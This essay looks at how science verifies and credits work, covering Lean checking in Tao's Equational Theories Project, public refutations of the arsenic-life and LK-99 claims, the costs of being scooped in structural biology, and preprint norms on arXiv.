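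In September 2024 Tao announced the Equational Theories Project, and in *Proposing a universal algebra exploration using Lean* (Tao, 2024) he told Lean users that the program would verify all contributions. The project's goal was to determine whether every operation that obeys one simple algebraic law must also obey another. Examples of these laws are the commutative law, x ∘ y = y ∘ x, and the associative law, (x ∘ y) ∘ z = x ∘ (y ∘ z), where ∘ can stand for any operation that combines two things.

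A single counterexample is enough to show that a commutative operation need not be associative. Let ∘ mean "take the average". The order of the two numbers does not matter, so the operation is commutative, but it is not associative, because (0 ∘ 0) ∘ 4 is 2 while 0 ∘ (0 ∘ 4) is 1. The project took the 4,694 simplest laws and asked, for each of the 22,028,942 ordered pairs, whether the first law implies the second.

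Volunteers in the Equational Theories Project answered more than 99% of its questions within days, mostly by computer search. A month later, 238 remained. The hardest took months and more than 4,000 lines of code, and the project finished on 14 April 2025. More than fifty people contributed, including some without graduate training in mathematics. Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) report in *The Equational Theories Project* that contributors claimed tasks on a public website to avoid duplicating work, then submitted proofs. Software ran each proof through Lean and further checkers, which looked for forbidden axioms among other things. A maintainer reviewed the code before adding it to the collection.

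A proof can take months to find, but a computer can check a formal one much faster. A moderator on Gowers's blog had to understand a stranger's argument or trust the stranger. Lean checks a proof the same way whether a schoolteacher or a Fields medallist submits it, so a wrong proof wastes almost nobody's time but its author's. Merton's norm that scientists should judge claims by impersonal criteria is rarely so easy to follow. Bolan and colleagues report that many of the project's informal proofs contained non-trivial errors, so the checking was necessary.

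Machine checking also works on proofs that no referee could read. Bolan and colleagues compare their project to the Busy Beaver Challenge, another online collaboration. Its volunteers wanted to find the maximum number of steps that a Turing machine (a simple mathematical model of a computer) with five internal states can take before it stops. They analysed about 180 million machines and found that the maximum is 47,176,870 steps. A referee checking one machine a second around the clock would need more than five years. The volunteers wrote the final proof in Coq, a program similar to Lean, so that a computer could check it.

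### What a proof checker cannot judge

Lean checks a proof against a formal statement, but a person has to decide whether the statement matches what the mathematician meant. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, a famous open problem, and mistakenly defines "prime" as "odd". Every even number greater than 2 is 1 plus another odd number, so Lean would accept a very short proof, which would be valid but would prove nothing about primes. This is why the maintainers of the Equational Theories Project had to review definitions and theorem statements themselves.

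They were also responsible for everything outside Lean. The formal proofs cover about 600,000 of the 22 million answers, and ordinary programs derived the rest from those. Lean's kernel can also have rare bugs, and the project used an independent checker partly to guard against them.

Mathematicians also have to judge whether a theorem is worth proving or a construction is new, because Lean cannot. The mathematician John Baez said the Equational Theories Project seemed to him "a colossal waste of time". Tao later asked him about an algebraic construction from the project, and Baez, an expert in the area, had never seen it before. Lean can check only what people can state as mathematics, so it could confirm the arithmetic in a chemist's notebook but not that she had weighed the salt correctly.

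Credit is also still a problem, though the project handled it differently from Polymath. Its paper lists 34 authors by name, including Pace Nielsen, and Tao (2025) told the group that a public contributions file would be the main record of each person's work. Hiring committees may not know how to judge such a file. After an earlier Lean project in 2023, Johan Commelin, who directs Lean's mathematical library, pointed out that nobody yet knew how the job market would value this kind of work. Tao offered to mention people's contributions in letters of reference, but few organisers' letters are as influential as his.

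## Correcting errors in public: arsenic life and LK-99

Scientists have to find and correct errors in laboratory work themselves, because Lean cannot check it. They did much of this in public after two spectacular claims, one about a bacterium in 2010 and one about a superconductor in 2023, so most of the steps can be dated.

### Arsenic in place of phosphorus

On 2 December 2010 the journal *Science* published a paper online by Felisa Wolfe-Simon, a NASA research fellow, and 11 colleagues. They reported that a bacterium they had found in the mud of Mono Lake, a salty, arsenic-rich lake in California, could grow by using arsenic instead of phosphorus. All known life needs phosphorus, which forms part of the backbone of DNA. Arsenic is poisonous partly because it behaves so much like phosphorus that cells take it up instead. NASA held a press conference and presented the finding as a breakthrough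 in the search for life beyond Earth.

The team had grown the bacterium, GFAJ-1, in a liquid with plenty of arsenate and no added phosphate, the forms in which cells take up arsenic and phosphorus. The bacteria multiplied, but hardly grew when the team left out the arsenate too. The team then extracted DNA from the arsenate-fed bacteria and found arsenic in it.

The next day the biochemist John Sutherland objected that DNA built with arsenic would not be stable in water, as National Geographic's *Arsenic bacteria* reports. On 4 December Rosie Redfield, a microbiologist at the University of British Columbia, posted a long critique, *Arsenic-associated bacteria (NASA's claims)* (2010), on her blog, RRResearch. She wrote it mainly to clarify her own thoughts and expected only a few researchers to read it.

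Redfield pointed out that the liquid did contain phosphate, about 3.1 micromoles per litre, from impurities in the ingredients. That is about 1.9 × 10¹⁵ phosphorus atoms per millilitre. She estimated that a starved cell needs about 2 × 10⁷ atoms, so the impurity could support about 9.5 × 10⁷ cells per millilitre, more than the 2 × 10⁷ to 3 × 10⁷ the team had counted.

She also doubted that the arsenic was in the DNA. The team had run the DNA through a gel, cut out the slice that contained it and apparently analysed the whole slice without washing the DNA first. Arsenate from the liquid could therefore have been in the slice too. The slice held only about twice as much arsenic, relative to its carbon, as one from bacteria that had received no arsenate.

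Redfield's post drew 280 comments. One reader corrected her figure for how fast the bacteria doubled. She also fixed a misplaced decimal point in the phosphate calculation and said so in the post. Another reader suggested spinning the DNA in caesium chloride, which sorts molecules by density, because DNA containing arsenic should be denser. Redfield's collaborators later used that method.

But Redfield also called the paper "lots of flim-flam" and wondered whether its authors were bad scientists or were unscrupulously pushing NASA's agenda. Readers could check her phosphate calculation but not her guesses about motives, which didn't help settle whether the DNA contained arsenic.

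### The authors insist on peer review

On 5 December the science journalist Carl Zimmer sent the authors two critiques, Redfield's and one by another microbiologist, Alex Bradley. As Zimmer recounts in *arseniclife goes longform and history gets squished* (2011), Ronald Oremland, who led the research, replied that scientists who used the media to debate a journal article had "crossed a sacred boundary". Wolfe-Simon agreed and wrote that any discussion would have to go through peer review. Oremland later explained their refusal by saying that hundreds of blogs had wanted immediate answers. They may eventually have done so, but Zimmer knew of only two blog critiques on the weekend when the authors refused.

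Less than two weeks later, on 16 December, the authors did answer publicly. RRResearch's *Preliminary Response to Questions Concerning the Science Article* (2010) gives part of their statement with Redfield's replies. They argued that the gel slice contained more than twice the background level of arsenic, and that X-ray measurements showed arsenic bound inside organic molecules. Redfield replied that they had done only some of the steps in a standard DNA purification.

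*Science* held the paper back from print until 3 June 2011, when it appeared with eight technical comments from critics and a reply. Wolfe-Simon, Blum and colleagues (2011) gave a reasonable answer about the phosphate in that reply, *Response to Comments on "A Bacterium That Can Grow Using Arsenic Instead of Phosphorus"*. Every flask contained the same impurity, they wrote, yet the bacteria failed to grow in the flasks without arsenate. They also calculated that phosphorus must make up at least 0.13% of a cell's dry weight, and their cells contained only 0.019%.

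Redfield answered the point about weight in Scientific American's *From the Shadows to the Spotlight to the Dustbin* (2011). Microscope pictures showed the arsenate-fed cells swollen with what she identified as a waxy store of carbon, which bacteria build up when they have plenty of sugar but can no longer divide. The wax adds weight but no phosphorus, so phosphorus makes up a smaller percentage of the cell's weight even if the amount hasn't changed. To explain the results from the flasks without arsenate, some critics suggested that arsenate stimulates the bacterium to scavenge phosphate more efficiently. The authors called this plausible but thought it did not fit their other data. They accepted that only further research would resolve some of the concerns and promised to send GFAJ-1 to other laboratories.

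### Redfield repeats the experiment on her blog

Few scientists wanted to do that research. Redfield advised others to try it only if they had nothing better to do, because the claim was so unlikely to be true. She went ahead because the claim had received so much publicity and nobody else had volunteered. Before she started, she announced that she would test whether arsenate helps the bacteria grow when phosphate is scarce and whether it gets into their DNA, and she predicted that it would do neither. She then kept an open notebook on her blog.

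Her first contrary result came on 2 August 2011, and Zimmer (2011), in *Did Rosie Redfield just refute #arseniclife on her blog?*, reported it the same day. The bacteria could grow at a phosphate level that the original team had considered too low. According to Check Hayden, in *Open Research Casts Doubt on Arsenic Life* (2011), Redfield also found that arsenic killed them, but other researchers who worked with the strain thought it was too early to say that she had refuted the paper. Their caution was sensible, because in later experiments, which started from bacteria already grown in arsenate, cultures with and without it reached similar densities. A reader who stopped following the notebook in August would therefore have believed a claim that the finished paper does not support.

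The strain also did not grow in the original medium until Redfield added a little of an amino acid, so the original team could say that she had tested different conditions. Redfield's group suggested that the original team's arsenate might have contained an impurity that fed the bacteria in the same way, but they could not confirm it.

Redfield purified the DNA and sent it to Marshall Reaves, a graduate student at Princeton, who found no arsenic in it. She posted the result on her blog in January 2012. In Scientific American's *Study Fails to Confirm Existence of Arsenic-Based Life* (2012), the biochemist David Borhani asked for further controls, including one to show the smallest amount of arsenic the method could detect. The group's preprint, which became public at the beginning of February, supplied that figure. According to *Absence of detectable arsenate in DNA from arsenate-grown GFAJ-1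 cells* (Reaves, Sinha and colleagues, 2012), the method could have detected arsenic if it had replaced as little as 0.1% of the phosphorus, whereas the original team had estimated that it replaced 4%.

According to the preprint, the arsenic in the original samples was probably contamination that purification had not removed. After a first round of purification, the Princeton samples contained arsenate at levels similar to those in the 2010 paper. Three rinses in distilled water removed most of it, which would not have happened if it had been part of the DNA. The DNA also stayed in long pieces after two months in a refrigerator, although arsenic bonds should have broken in that time.

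Wolfe-Simon again said that she hoped to see the work in a peer-reviewed journal. Scientific American's *Notorious Arsenic-Tolerant Bacterium Needs Phosphorus After All* (2012) reports that *Science* published Redfield's paper on 8 July 2012, together with a second refutation from Julia Vorholt's laboratory in Zurich. So a year of blogging about the experiment did not stop Redfield from publishing it in a leading journal. She had not worried about being scooped either, but her case is weak evidence about that risk, since most scientists thought the experiment was not worth doing.

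Jean-Claude Bradley told Check Hayden that none of this would have happened if other scientists had been able to read the original team's notebooks. He may have been right that someone would have caught the purification problem sooner. But Redfield found it by reading the published paper, and the journal's reviewers had the same information. She later suggested that the editors might have picked reviewers who knew the advanced measuring techniques but not basic microbiology. If so, knowing more microbiology would have helped the reviewers more than seeing the notebooks.

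### A retraction after fourteen years

*Science* did not retract the 2010 paper when it published the refutations. At the time, its editors retracted papers to warn readers about manipulated data or when authors reported a problem, and nobody suspected fraud. The editor-in-chief, Holden Thorp, retracted the paper on 24 July 2025. In his notice, reproduced in Why Evolution Is True's *Science finally retracts the 2010 “arsenic life” paper* (2025), he explained that the journal now also retracts papers whose experiments do not support their key conclusions. In a separate blog post, Thorp and the executive editor, Valda Vinson, attributed the results to contamination.

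All the surviving authors objected. Ten of them signed a letter standing by their data, though they admitted they could have written and discussed the work more carefully. They argued that the notice alleged neither misconduct nor error, and that disputes about what data mean are a normal part of science. Thorp and Vinson replied that the guidelines of the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, have long allowed editors to retract a paper for an honest mistake.

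The geochemist Ariel Anbar, one of the authors, made a narrower complaint in Retraction Watch's *After 15 years of controversy, Science retracts ‘arsenic life’ paper* (2025). The editors had made the charge of contamination in their blog post, which the authors had not seen in advance, but left it out of the retraction notice. Thorp said that notices do not usually go into so much detail. Anbar is right about this, because the notice is what future readers of the paper will see, and they should be able to learn from it what went wrong. His broader argument, that the dispute is only about interpretation, is less convincing, because Reaves and colleagues rinsed arsenate out of DNA from the same strain, which is evidence about what the sample contained.

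Scientists outside the team disagreed about whether to retract an honest paper that was wrong. In Scientific American's *‘Arsenic Life’ Microbe Study Retracted after 15 Years of Controversy* (2025), the chemist Steven Benner, the sceptic at NASA's press conference, argued that the paper should stay as a lesson in how science fixes mistakes. The biologist Patricia Foster supported the retraction because other papers were still citing the study and its readers needed a warning. According to Horizons' *Dispute about retracting an article* (2026), the chemist Martyn Poliakoff wondered whether a prominent warning would have been enough.

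The journal began to consider retracting the paper after a reporter from *The New York Times* contacted it in 2024 for a profile of Wolfe-Simon, who had left science after intense online criticism. No new experiment prompted the retraction. The editors' blog post condemned the personal abuse she and her co-authors had received. She was one of 12 authors, but most of the attention had fallen on her.

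### A rock that seemed to float

A superconductor carries electric current with no resistance and pushes magnetic fields out of its interior. Known superconductors work only at low temperatures or under extreme pressure, so one that worked at room temperature and ordinary pressure would be very useful. On 22 July 2023, a South Korean team posted two preprints on arXiv about a material they called LK-99, a lead phosphate mineral in which copper replaces some of the lead. The team reported that it was a superconductor at ordinary pressure and at temperatures up to about 400 kelvin (127 °C).

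*Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99* (2023) lists the team's main evidence. A video showed a piece of LK-99 partly levitating over a magnet. The material strongly repelled magnetic fields up to 350 kelvin, and this behaviour changed near 400 kelvin. Its resistance dropped sharply at about the same temperature. When the team increased the current, the voltage jumped abruptly, as it does when a superconductor carries too much current to stay superconducting. But resistance can drop sharply and still be well above zero, and a sample that keeps one edge on the magnet may be an ordinary magnetic material.

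The preprints appeared within hours of each other, one with three authors and the other with six. Only Sukbae Lee and Ji-Hoon Kim were on both. Lee told the Korean press that Young-Wan Kwon, the third author of the three-author paper, had posted it without the others' permission. Hyun-Tak Kim, an author of the six-author paper, complained that the three-author paper had many defects. The arXiv timestamps showed which preprint came first, but this did not resolve who deserved to be an author. Gowers had avoided this kind of quarrel by settling the authorship of Polymath papers in advance.

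Within five days, the physicist Michael Norman had raised a sound objection in *Science*'s news pages: the mineral without copper is an insulator, and a little copper should not change its electrical behaviour much. Laboratories were already trying the recipe. Before the end of July, *Synthesis of possible room temperature superconductor LK-99* (Kumar, Karn and Awana, 2023) reported that a sample made in New Delhi with the same heat treatment showed no sign of bulk superconductivity. In August, *Synthesis and characterisation of LK-99* (Timokhin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported no signs of superconductivity in samples made in Manchester. *On the Experimental Evidence for Possible Superconductivity in LK99* (Singh, Gautam and colleagues, 2023) reported that LK-99 made by another Delhi team behaved as an insulator and did not expel magnetic fields.

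Some early reports seemed to support the claim. *Absence of superconductivity in LK-99 at ambient conditions* (2023) mentions one group that reported superconductivity below 110 kelvin, far colder than the Korean team had claimed, and another that reported levitation at room temperature. Theorists had also published calculations suggesting that superconductivity was possible. Preprints made these results public as quickly as the failed replications, so for a few weeks a reader without a background in physics would have struggled to tell which results to trust.

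An impurity explained the sharp drop in resistance. The recipe combines a lead compound that contains sulphur with a compound of copper and phosphorus, and some of the copper and sulphur end up as copper sulphide, Cu₂S. When Cu₂S warms past a certain temperature, its atoms rearrange into a different crystal structure and its resistance changes abruptly. *First order transition in Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O (0.9&lt;x&lt;1.1) containing Cu2S* (2023) reports measurements of Cu₂S alone and mixed with LK-99. The mixture's resistance dropped sharply at the temperature the Korean team had reported, but never reached zero.

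Purer samples supported this explanation. *Absence of superconductivity in LK-99 at ambient conditions* reports no superconductivity at room temperature in LK-99 made from improved ingredients. Another group found that fragments that half levitated were ferromagnetic, meaning they responded to a magnet much as iron does. By November, *Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99* had concluded "with confidence" that the material was not a room-temperature superconductor.

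### Three intervals

The two cases had similar beginnings, but the later steps took very different amounts of time.

| Time from the claim | Arsenic life | LK-99 |
|---|---|---|
| To the first sound objection | 1 to 2 days | 5 days or less |
| To the first contrary experiment | 8 months | 9 days or less |
| To a change in the formal record | 6 months (technical comments); 14 years and 7 months (retraction) | No known retraction |

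The last row depends on what counts as the record. No journal editor could retract the LK-99 preprints, and arXiv does not remove a paper just because its claim turns out to be wrong. The team also published an article in a Korean journal. The reference list of *Investigation into the nature behind the interesting half levitation behavior* (2023) includes what looks like a correction to that article, rather than a retraction. The same list shows that Kumar and colleagues' replication was published in a peer-reviewed journal in 2023. A physicist who searches for LK-99 will therefore find the refutations easily, but someone who follows an old link to a preprint may not find them.

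Experts objected within days in both cases, even though Wolfe-Simon's team published in a traditional journal after peer review and the LK-99 team posted preprints, so the original teams' openness does not explain the speed of the first objections. It helped that the critics could publish at once. Redfield's post appeared six months before the technical comments, and readers of her notebook saw her first growth result 11 months before *Science* published the finished paper.

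Publicity probably explains why anyone ran the experiments. Redfield said she would repeat the arsenic work because of it, and without it she would have had good reason to leave the claim alone. Laboratories had another reason to test LK-99, because a room-temperature superconductor would have been worth a fortune. Press attention mattered again in 2025, when *Science* cited media inquiries as one sign that scientists were still discussing the arsenic paper.

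The first test of arsenic life came after eight months and the first test of LK-99 after about a week, most likely because LK-99 was easier to replicate. Both claims were famous, so fame does not explain the difference. LK-99 required a furnace, common chemicals and no special pressure, and its recipe was online. To test arsenic life, Redfield had to obtain a living strain from the team she was criticising, then find out why it would not grow. Preprints and social media had also become more common by 2023, and two cases are too few to separate the effect of that change from the difference in difficulty.

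The long wait for the arsenic retraction had little to do with any of these. *Science* had published the evidence in 2012, but its editors retracted the paper only after they had changed their policy and a journalist had asked about the paper.

### Errors that leave no history

Both cases are in this comparison because they became famous, so they are a poor guide to how quickly scientists correct ordinary mistakes. Check Hayden mentions an earlier blog refutation, in which chemists tested a report that sodium hydride, normally a strong reducing agent, could oxidise an alcohol. That claim was astonishing too. A dull claim with the same kind of contamination might never attract a critic like Redfield, and ordinary preprints seldom receive public comments.

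Even a paper that experts have criticised in print may stay unchanged. Retraction Watch asked Thorp whether *Science* would now review its other papers with published technical comments, and he said it had no plans to. The journal waits for a detailed technical challenge and for data it can examine without the authors' help.

To measure how fast errors usually get corrected, researchers would have to choose papers without knowing which were wrong, repeat the experiments, and check how many of the failures someone had already noticed. Counting retractions or famous disputes misses every error that nobody found.

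## What being scooped costs: races in structural biology

Famous priority disputes are a poor guide to what usually happens when a team is scooped. The losing team may quietly drop its project, and then nobody outside learns that there was a race. Structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules, leave more of a record. Since the late 1990s, nearly all their journals have required them to deposit each finished structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publishing a paper about it. The archive therefore holds dated records even of projects that never led to a paper.

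### Two teams, one protein

The archive withholds a new structure until the paper comes out, usually two to six months after the deposit. Even the journal's editors and reviewers see only a receipt. If no paper appears within a year, the archive releases the structure.

In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, the economists Hill and Stein (2025) used these dates to find races, in which two teams had deposited the same protein, or a very similar one, before the archive released either structure, so neither could have copied the other's deposit. They counted the team whose structure was released first as the winner and the other as scooped.

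In one race, teams at Leiden University and the University of California, Irvine, solved the structure of the same enzyme bound to its partner protein. The Leiden team collected its X-ray data in February 2012, seven months before the Irvine team, but Irvine deposited its structure on 27 March 2013, a week before Leiden. Irvine's structure came out in June and Leiden's in August. Irvine published its paper in *Science*, while Leiden published in the less prominent *Journal of Molecular Biology*. Over five years, the Irvine paper received 52 citations and the Leiden paper 39.

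Hill and Stein found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017. These involved 3,279 of the 67,297 projects they examined, or about 5%. Top-50 universities produced 28% of winning projects and only 22% of losing ones, so luck did not decide every race. But adjusting for the teams' location, experience and publication record hardly changed Hill and Stein's results.

### The loser's share of the credit

About 88% of winning projects led to a paper, and losing projects were only 2.6 percentage points less likely to do so. Losing projects were also about 20% less likely to appear in one of the field's ten leading journals, and they received 21% fewer citations over five years.

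Winning projects received 28.8 citations on average, and losing projects received 21% fewer, or about 22.8. The loser therefore got 44% of the pair's combined citations. The Leiden paper's share was 43%. Economists' models of research races often give the loser no credit, as did the two-stage example of Heesen's argument. If second place gets nearly as much credit as first, scientists have less reason to hide their results from competitors.

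Journal placement accounted for most of the citation loss. When both papers appeared in ranked journals, the losing paper received 16% fewer citations, but the gap shrank to 4% once Hill and Stein controlled for journal. *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell* published some losing papers, but 90% were already under review when the rival's structure came out. One publisher would share its submission dates only on condition of anonymity, because it did not want public evidence that it published scooped papers.

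Teams that lost the race but published their structures within a month of the winner lost no citations, while those eight months behind lost about half. The delay may not explain the whole difference, since some teams may have been slow because their projects were in trouble.

### Careers and reputations

Scientists who lost a race also tended to have weaker careers afterwards. Over the next five years, they were about 6% less likely than winners to publish another paper linked to the archive, and their later work received 20% fewer citations. The citation gap was 34% for scientists within seven years of their first publication and 16% for more experienced ones. Newer scientists who lost were also 12% less likely to publish anything further in the life sciences. Those who stayed in research published about as many papers as the winners. After ten years, the differences were smaller and too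 uncertain to rely on.

A laboratory's reputation affected how much credit it got for winning a race. Hill and Stein used each laboratory's past publications and university to predict how many citations it would normally attract, then used those predictions to split the laboratories into better-known and lesser-known halves.

| Who won the race | Winner's share of the pair's citations |
|---|---|
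| A laboratory of similar reputation to the loser's | 55% |
| A better-known laboratory, against a lesser-known one | 65% |
| A lesser-known laboratory, against a better-known one | 46% |

A lesser-known laboratory could therefore publish first and still receive less than half the credit. Better work by the famous laboratories probably does not explain this, because two standard measures of a structure's quality hardly differed between the groups. The credit did not follow Merton's norm of impersonal judgement. Date stamps on an open notebook would not solve the problem, because readers of these papers could already see which came first.

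### What scientists feared

In 2019 Hill and Stein emailed 8,984 structural biologists, and 822 replied. They asked the biologists to imagine having just finished a very promising project, then to estimate the chance that a rival would publish first and what would happen to their own paper if a rival published in *Science*. Hill and Stein compared the answers with all the projects in the archive and with a smaller set closer to the imagined case. In each race in that set, one team reached a top journal and the other was scooped soon after depositing.

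| | Scientists' estimate | All projects | Closest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance of publishing anyway | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Citations lost | 59% | 21% | 13.5% |

Multiplying the chance of losing the race by the share of citations lost gives a rough average loss per finished project. The scientists' estimates give 27% × 59%, or about 16% of a paper's citations, while the measured figures give 3% × 21%, or about 0.6%. For a paper that would otherwise receive 29 citations, the estimates imply a loss of almost five citations and the measured figures about a fifth of one. The closest match gives 8% × 13.5%, or about 1.1%, so scientists still seem to overestimate the loss roughly fifteenfold. "They think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not," Hill told Kellogg Insight, in *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting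 Science* (2025).

This product leaves out the damage to later work and the loss of a paper in a prestigious journal, which may matter more to a hiring committee than citations do. It is also an average, and a young researcher with one project has more to lose than a professor with ten. The comparison is not exact either, because the measured loss includes unpublished papers, counted as having no citations, whereas the survey question seems to have been about a paper that did get published. Some respondents may also have understood scooping more broadly, to include a rival paper that made a similar point about the same protein.

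The 3% covers only the months between deposit and release, so its largest omission is probably the risk before a project is finished. Among projects with the necessary dates, Hill and Stein found 1,778 teams that had collected their X-ray data but not yet deposited a structure when a rival's came out, compared with 979 that lost after depositing. Teams that lost early took 1.4 years longer to get from data to deposit. They tended to add more structures and to write about what the protein did rather than only its shape. Many also used the winner's structure to help solve their own. They still received 28% fewer citations than the winners, and the data exclude teams that gave up before depositing anything.

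### Racing and quality

Fear of being scooped can change how scientists work even when it is exaggerated. A researcher with good X-ray data can spend more months refining her model of the protein, but each month gives a rival another chance to finish first. Important proteins attract more rivals, so their structures may be the most rushed.

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, tested this idea on 20,434 proteins, using the first structure deposited for each. They estimated each protein's importance from facts known beforehand, such as its gene, its species and how many papers had already discussed it. They then combined three measures of quality:

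- **Resolution:** how fine a detail the X-ray data can show, much like the resolution of a photograph.
- **R-free:** how well the model predicts about a tenth of the data, which the scientist sets aside while building it.
- **Ramachandran outliers:** how much of the protein's backbone bends at angles that real proteins rarely have.

The archive calculates or checks all three, so researchers cannot exaggerate the quality of their own work. The measures also reflect how well a team did the job, whereas citations depend partly on how interesting the protein is.

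Hill and Stein compared proteins at the 90th percentile of importance with proteins at the 10th. The more important proteins were about 60% more likely to be in a race. Teams finished the structures of these proteins two and a half months faster, and the structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

Important proteins might simply be harder to solve. Adjusting for the size of the molecule reduced the gap in quality by only about a tenth, but size is an imperfect measure of difficulty. So Hill and Stein also looked at structural genomics groups, whose job was to solve many different kinds of protein, whether or not they published a paper on each one. These groups published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other laboratories, so they had less reason to race. One of the groups was the Structural Genomics Consortium, some of whose scientists later kept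 open notebooks.

As proteins became more important, quality fell by about 0.26 standard deviations in the structural genomics groups and by about 0.65 in the other laboratories. Difficulty alone should have lowered quality equally in both, so Hill and Stein use the difference, roughly 0.4, as their estimate of the effect of competition. This estimate could be too low, because the structural genomics groups may have raced a little too. It also assumes that important proteins were equally hard for both kinds of laboratory.

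In an experiment, Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists how long they would take to finish an imagined project. Those told that a competitor was very unlikely said 17 months on average, and those told that one was very likely said 11. The second group also planned slightly fewer checks, such as repeating key experiments. More than 8,000 scientists in fields from ecology to optics answered the same questions. In every field they said they would hurry if they had a rival, and in most they also planned fewer checks. These answers are about imagined projects, but they agree with the records of real ones.

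Later teams recovered most of the quality that protein structures lost to rushing, but they took about three years on average to improve on a first attempt, and they usually had to start again. Suppose a scientist needs a year to solve a structure well, but rushes and publishes a blurrier version after six months. A second scientist who wants the sharper version must grow new crystals and work for the full year. Together they spend eighteen months on a structure that the first could have solved well in twelve.

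Hill and Stein estimate that such repeats have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The top figure counts every repeated structure, including some that scientists would have repeated without any race, for example when better equipment became available.

### Journals that accept the second paper

If journals cause most of the citation loss, they can also reduce it. In 2017 the editors of *eLife* said they would not penalise a paper under review because a similar one had appeared a few weeks or months earlier. The *PLOS Biology* staff editors announced in *The importance of being second* (2018) that they would consider papers that confirmed or extended a recently published study. They reasoned that a second group working in parallel has replicated the first group's finding, perhaps by accident.

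PLOS, the nonprofit that publishes the journal, later adopted the policy at its other journals that select papers for novelty. According to a later PLOS post, also called *The importance of being second*, a team can submit its paper up to six months after a similar study appears, and the journal will still treat it as new. The policy also covers rival papers that come out while the journal is considering the submission and, according to PLOS's *Complementary Research*, rival preprints. *Priority of discovery in the life sciences*, by Vale and Hyman, divides priority into two steps, disclosure and validation. These need not happen together, so a team can also post its own preprint to date its claim.

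PLOS says that the scooped papers its editors considered were thorough and of high quality. But PLOS is assessing its own policy, and it gives no measurements of whether scientists now rush less. Six months should be enough for a team that has nearly finished, but it would not have been enough for many of the teams that lost before depositing, whose structures came out on average about two years after the winner's. Some of those teams might have finished sooner if they had known that a good journal would accept the paper as it was. The policy does nothing about readers who give more credit to famous laboratories.

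### Why these figures do not price an open notebook

Hill and Stein measured the 3% risk of losing a race among people who mostly kept their work secret until they had finished it, so a scientist considering an open notebook cannot assume her risk would be the same. In their survey, 80% of structural biologists said they rarely or never circulated a preprint before publication. Crystallographers have a particular reason for secrecy, because good data are slow and expensive to produce but easy for a competitor to use. A notebook that showed each crystal and each set of X-ray data could therefore raise the risk well above 3%, but we cannot tell from these studies by how much.

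Losing a race may also have different consequences in other fields. A protein usually has one structure to find, so a second paper adds less than it would on an open-ended question. Alignment researchers sometimes reach similar results at the same time, but their methods and interpretations may differ enough for both papers to be useful. Mathematicians may value a second proof less than biologists value a second experiment. The races also took place before AI programs such as AlphaFold could predict protein structures accurately, so even structural biologists may face different risks now.

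Structural biologists were once more open about unfinished work. In the field's early days, a team that had grown crystals of a protein would often announce it in print. By custom, other teams then left that protein alone, so the first team could take its time solving the structure. As the field grew and fewer unsolved proteins remained, the custom became too hard to enforce, and scientists stopped telling each other what they were working on.

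## Preprint servers: the COVID-19 pandemic and the growth of AI-assisted papers

A scientist who fears being scooped can keep her work private until she has finished it and then post a preprint, which puts her name and a date on the result months before a journal would. Physicists and mathematicians have done this on arXiv since the 1990s. In *Is preprint the future of science?*, Xie, Shen and Wang (2021) examined 2.8 million preprints, of which arXiv held about 1.7 million by October 2020. In science as a whole, preprints made up only 6.4% of the papers that appeared in the first nine months of that year.

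### What arXiv checks

Hundreds of volunteer subject experts look over submissions to arXiv before they appear. *Volunteer Moderators*, a page on arXiv's website, describes the checks as quick. A moderator considers whether the paper is in the right subject area and whether professional researchers are likely to find it interesting. If she sees no problem, she does nothing and the paper goes online.

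Newcomers also need an endorsement from an author who has posted enough papers in the field over the past few years. The endorser vouches that the newcomer belongs in the field and should refuse anyone who doesn't know its basic facts, but arXiv does not expect endorsers to read the paper closely or confirm that it is correct.

Readers can therefore learn little from a paper's presence on arXiv about whether it is correct, but much more about when its ideas were posted. arXiv dates each version and keeps the earlier ones, so readers can check whether an author added an idea to an old paper later. If two teams reach the same result, anyone can look up who posted first.

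arXiv's dates do not settle every dispute over who was first. Suppose one mathematician posts a proof with a gap in March, a second posts a complete proof in May, and the first repairs the gap in June. arXiv records all three dates, but mathematicians still have to decide who proved the theorem. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *How many preprints have actually been printed and why*, raise a similar worry about authors who post unfinished work just to be first.

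In computing, early posting has become routine. *Everyone Else Does It* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 people who work on AI or on how humans use computers, nine of whom described posting preprints as a norm of their community. One had picked up the habit from her adviser without discussing it. Another remembered being able to spend a year on a good problem, and said that researchers now had to look for "low-hanging fruit". Interviewees mentioned being scooped as both a reason to post and a danger of posting. Fifteen interviews cannot show how common these views are, but the complaint about haste fits Hill and Stein's finding that scientists in many fields would hurry if they had a rival.

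Preprints also make it harder to review a paper without knowing who wrote it. Zhou and colleagues cite a study of two leading computer science conferences in which more than a third of reviewers admitted searching online for the papers they were reviewing. In another study they cite, the less confident reviewers tended to give higher scores to papers by well-known authors. A newcomer who posts early gets a public record of when the work appeared, but may lose the protection of anonymity.

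### Speed and citations

Xie and colleagues measured the time between each preprint's appearance online and its publication by a journal or conference. The average was about 14 months, with about seven months in biology and more than two years in economics, where peer review is notoriously slow. These figures cover only preprints that were later published, so they can understate the delay for a new server. Papers on medRxiv, a server for medical research, took an average of 103 days, but medRxiv was little more than a year old, and its slower papers were still under review.

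Published papers that also had a preprint received far more citations than those without one, with a median of 14.8 against 2.6. The ratio of average citations varied by field, from about two to one in mathematics to nearly eight to one in economics. Xie and colleagues describe this as a positive contribution by preprints, but they did not adjust for the papers' authors or quality.

A made-up example shows how much that can matter. Suppose 100 strong papers will get 30 citations each and 100 ordinary papers 10 each, whether or not anyone posts them early. Authors are prouder of the strong ones and post 80 of them, but only 20 of the ordinary ones. The posted papers then average 26 citations and the others 14, nearly the ratio in mathematics, although posting had no effect. Famous authors may also post more often, and a paper that comes out a year earlier has an extra year to collect citations.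 To find out how much posting itself contributes, researchers would have to compare closely matched papers or, better, randomly choose which ones to post.

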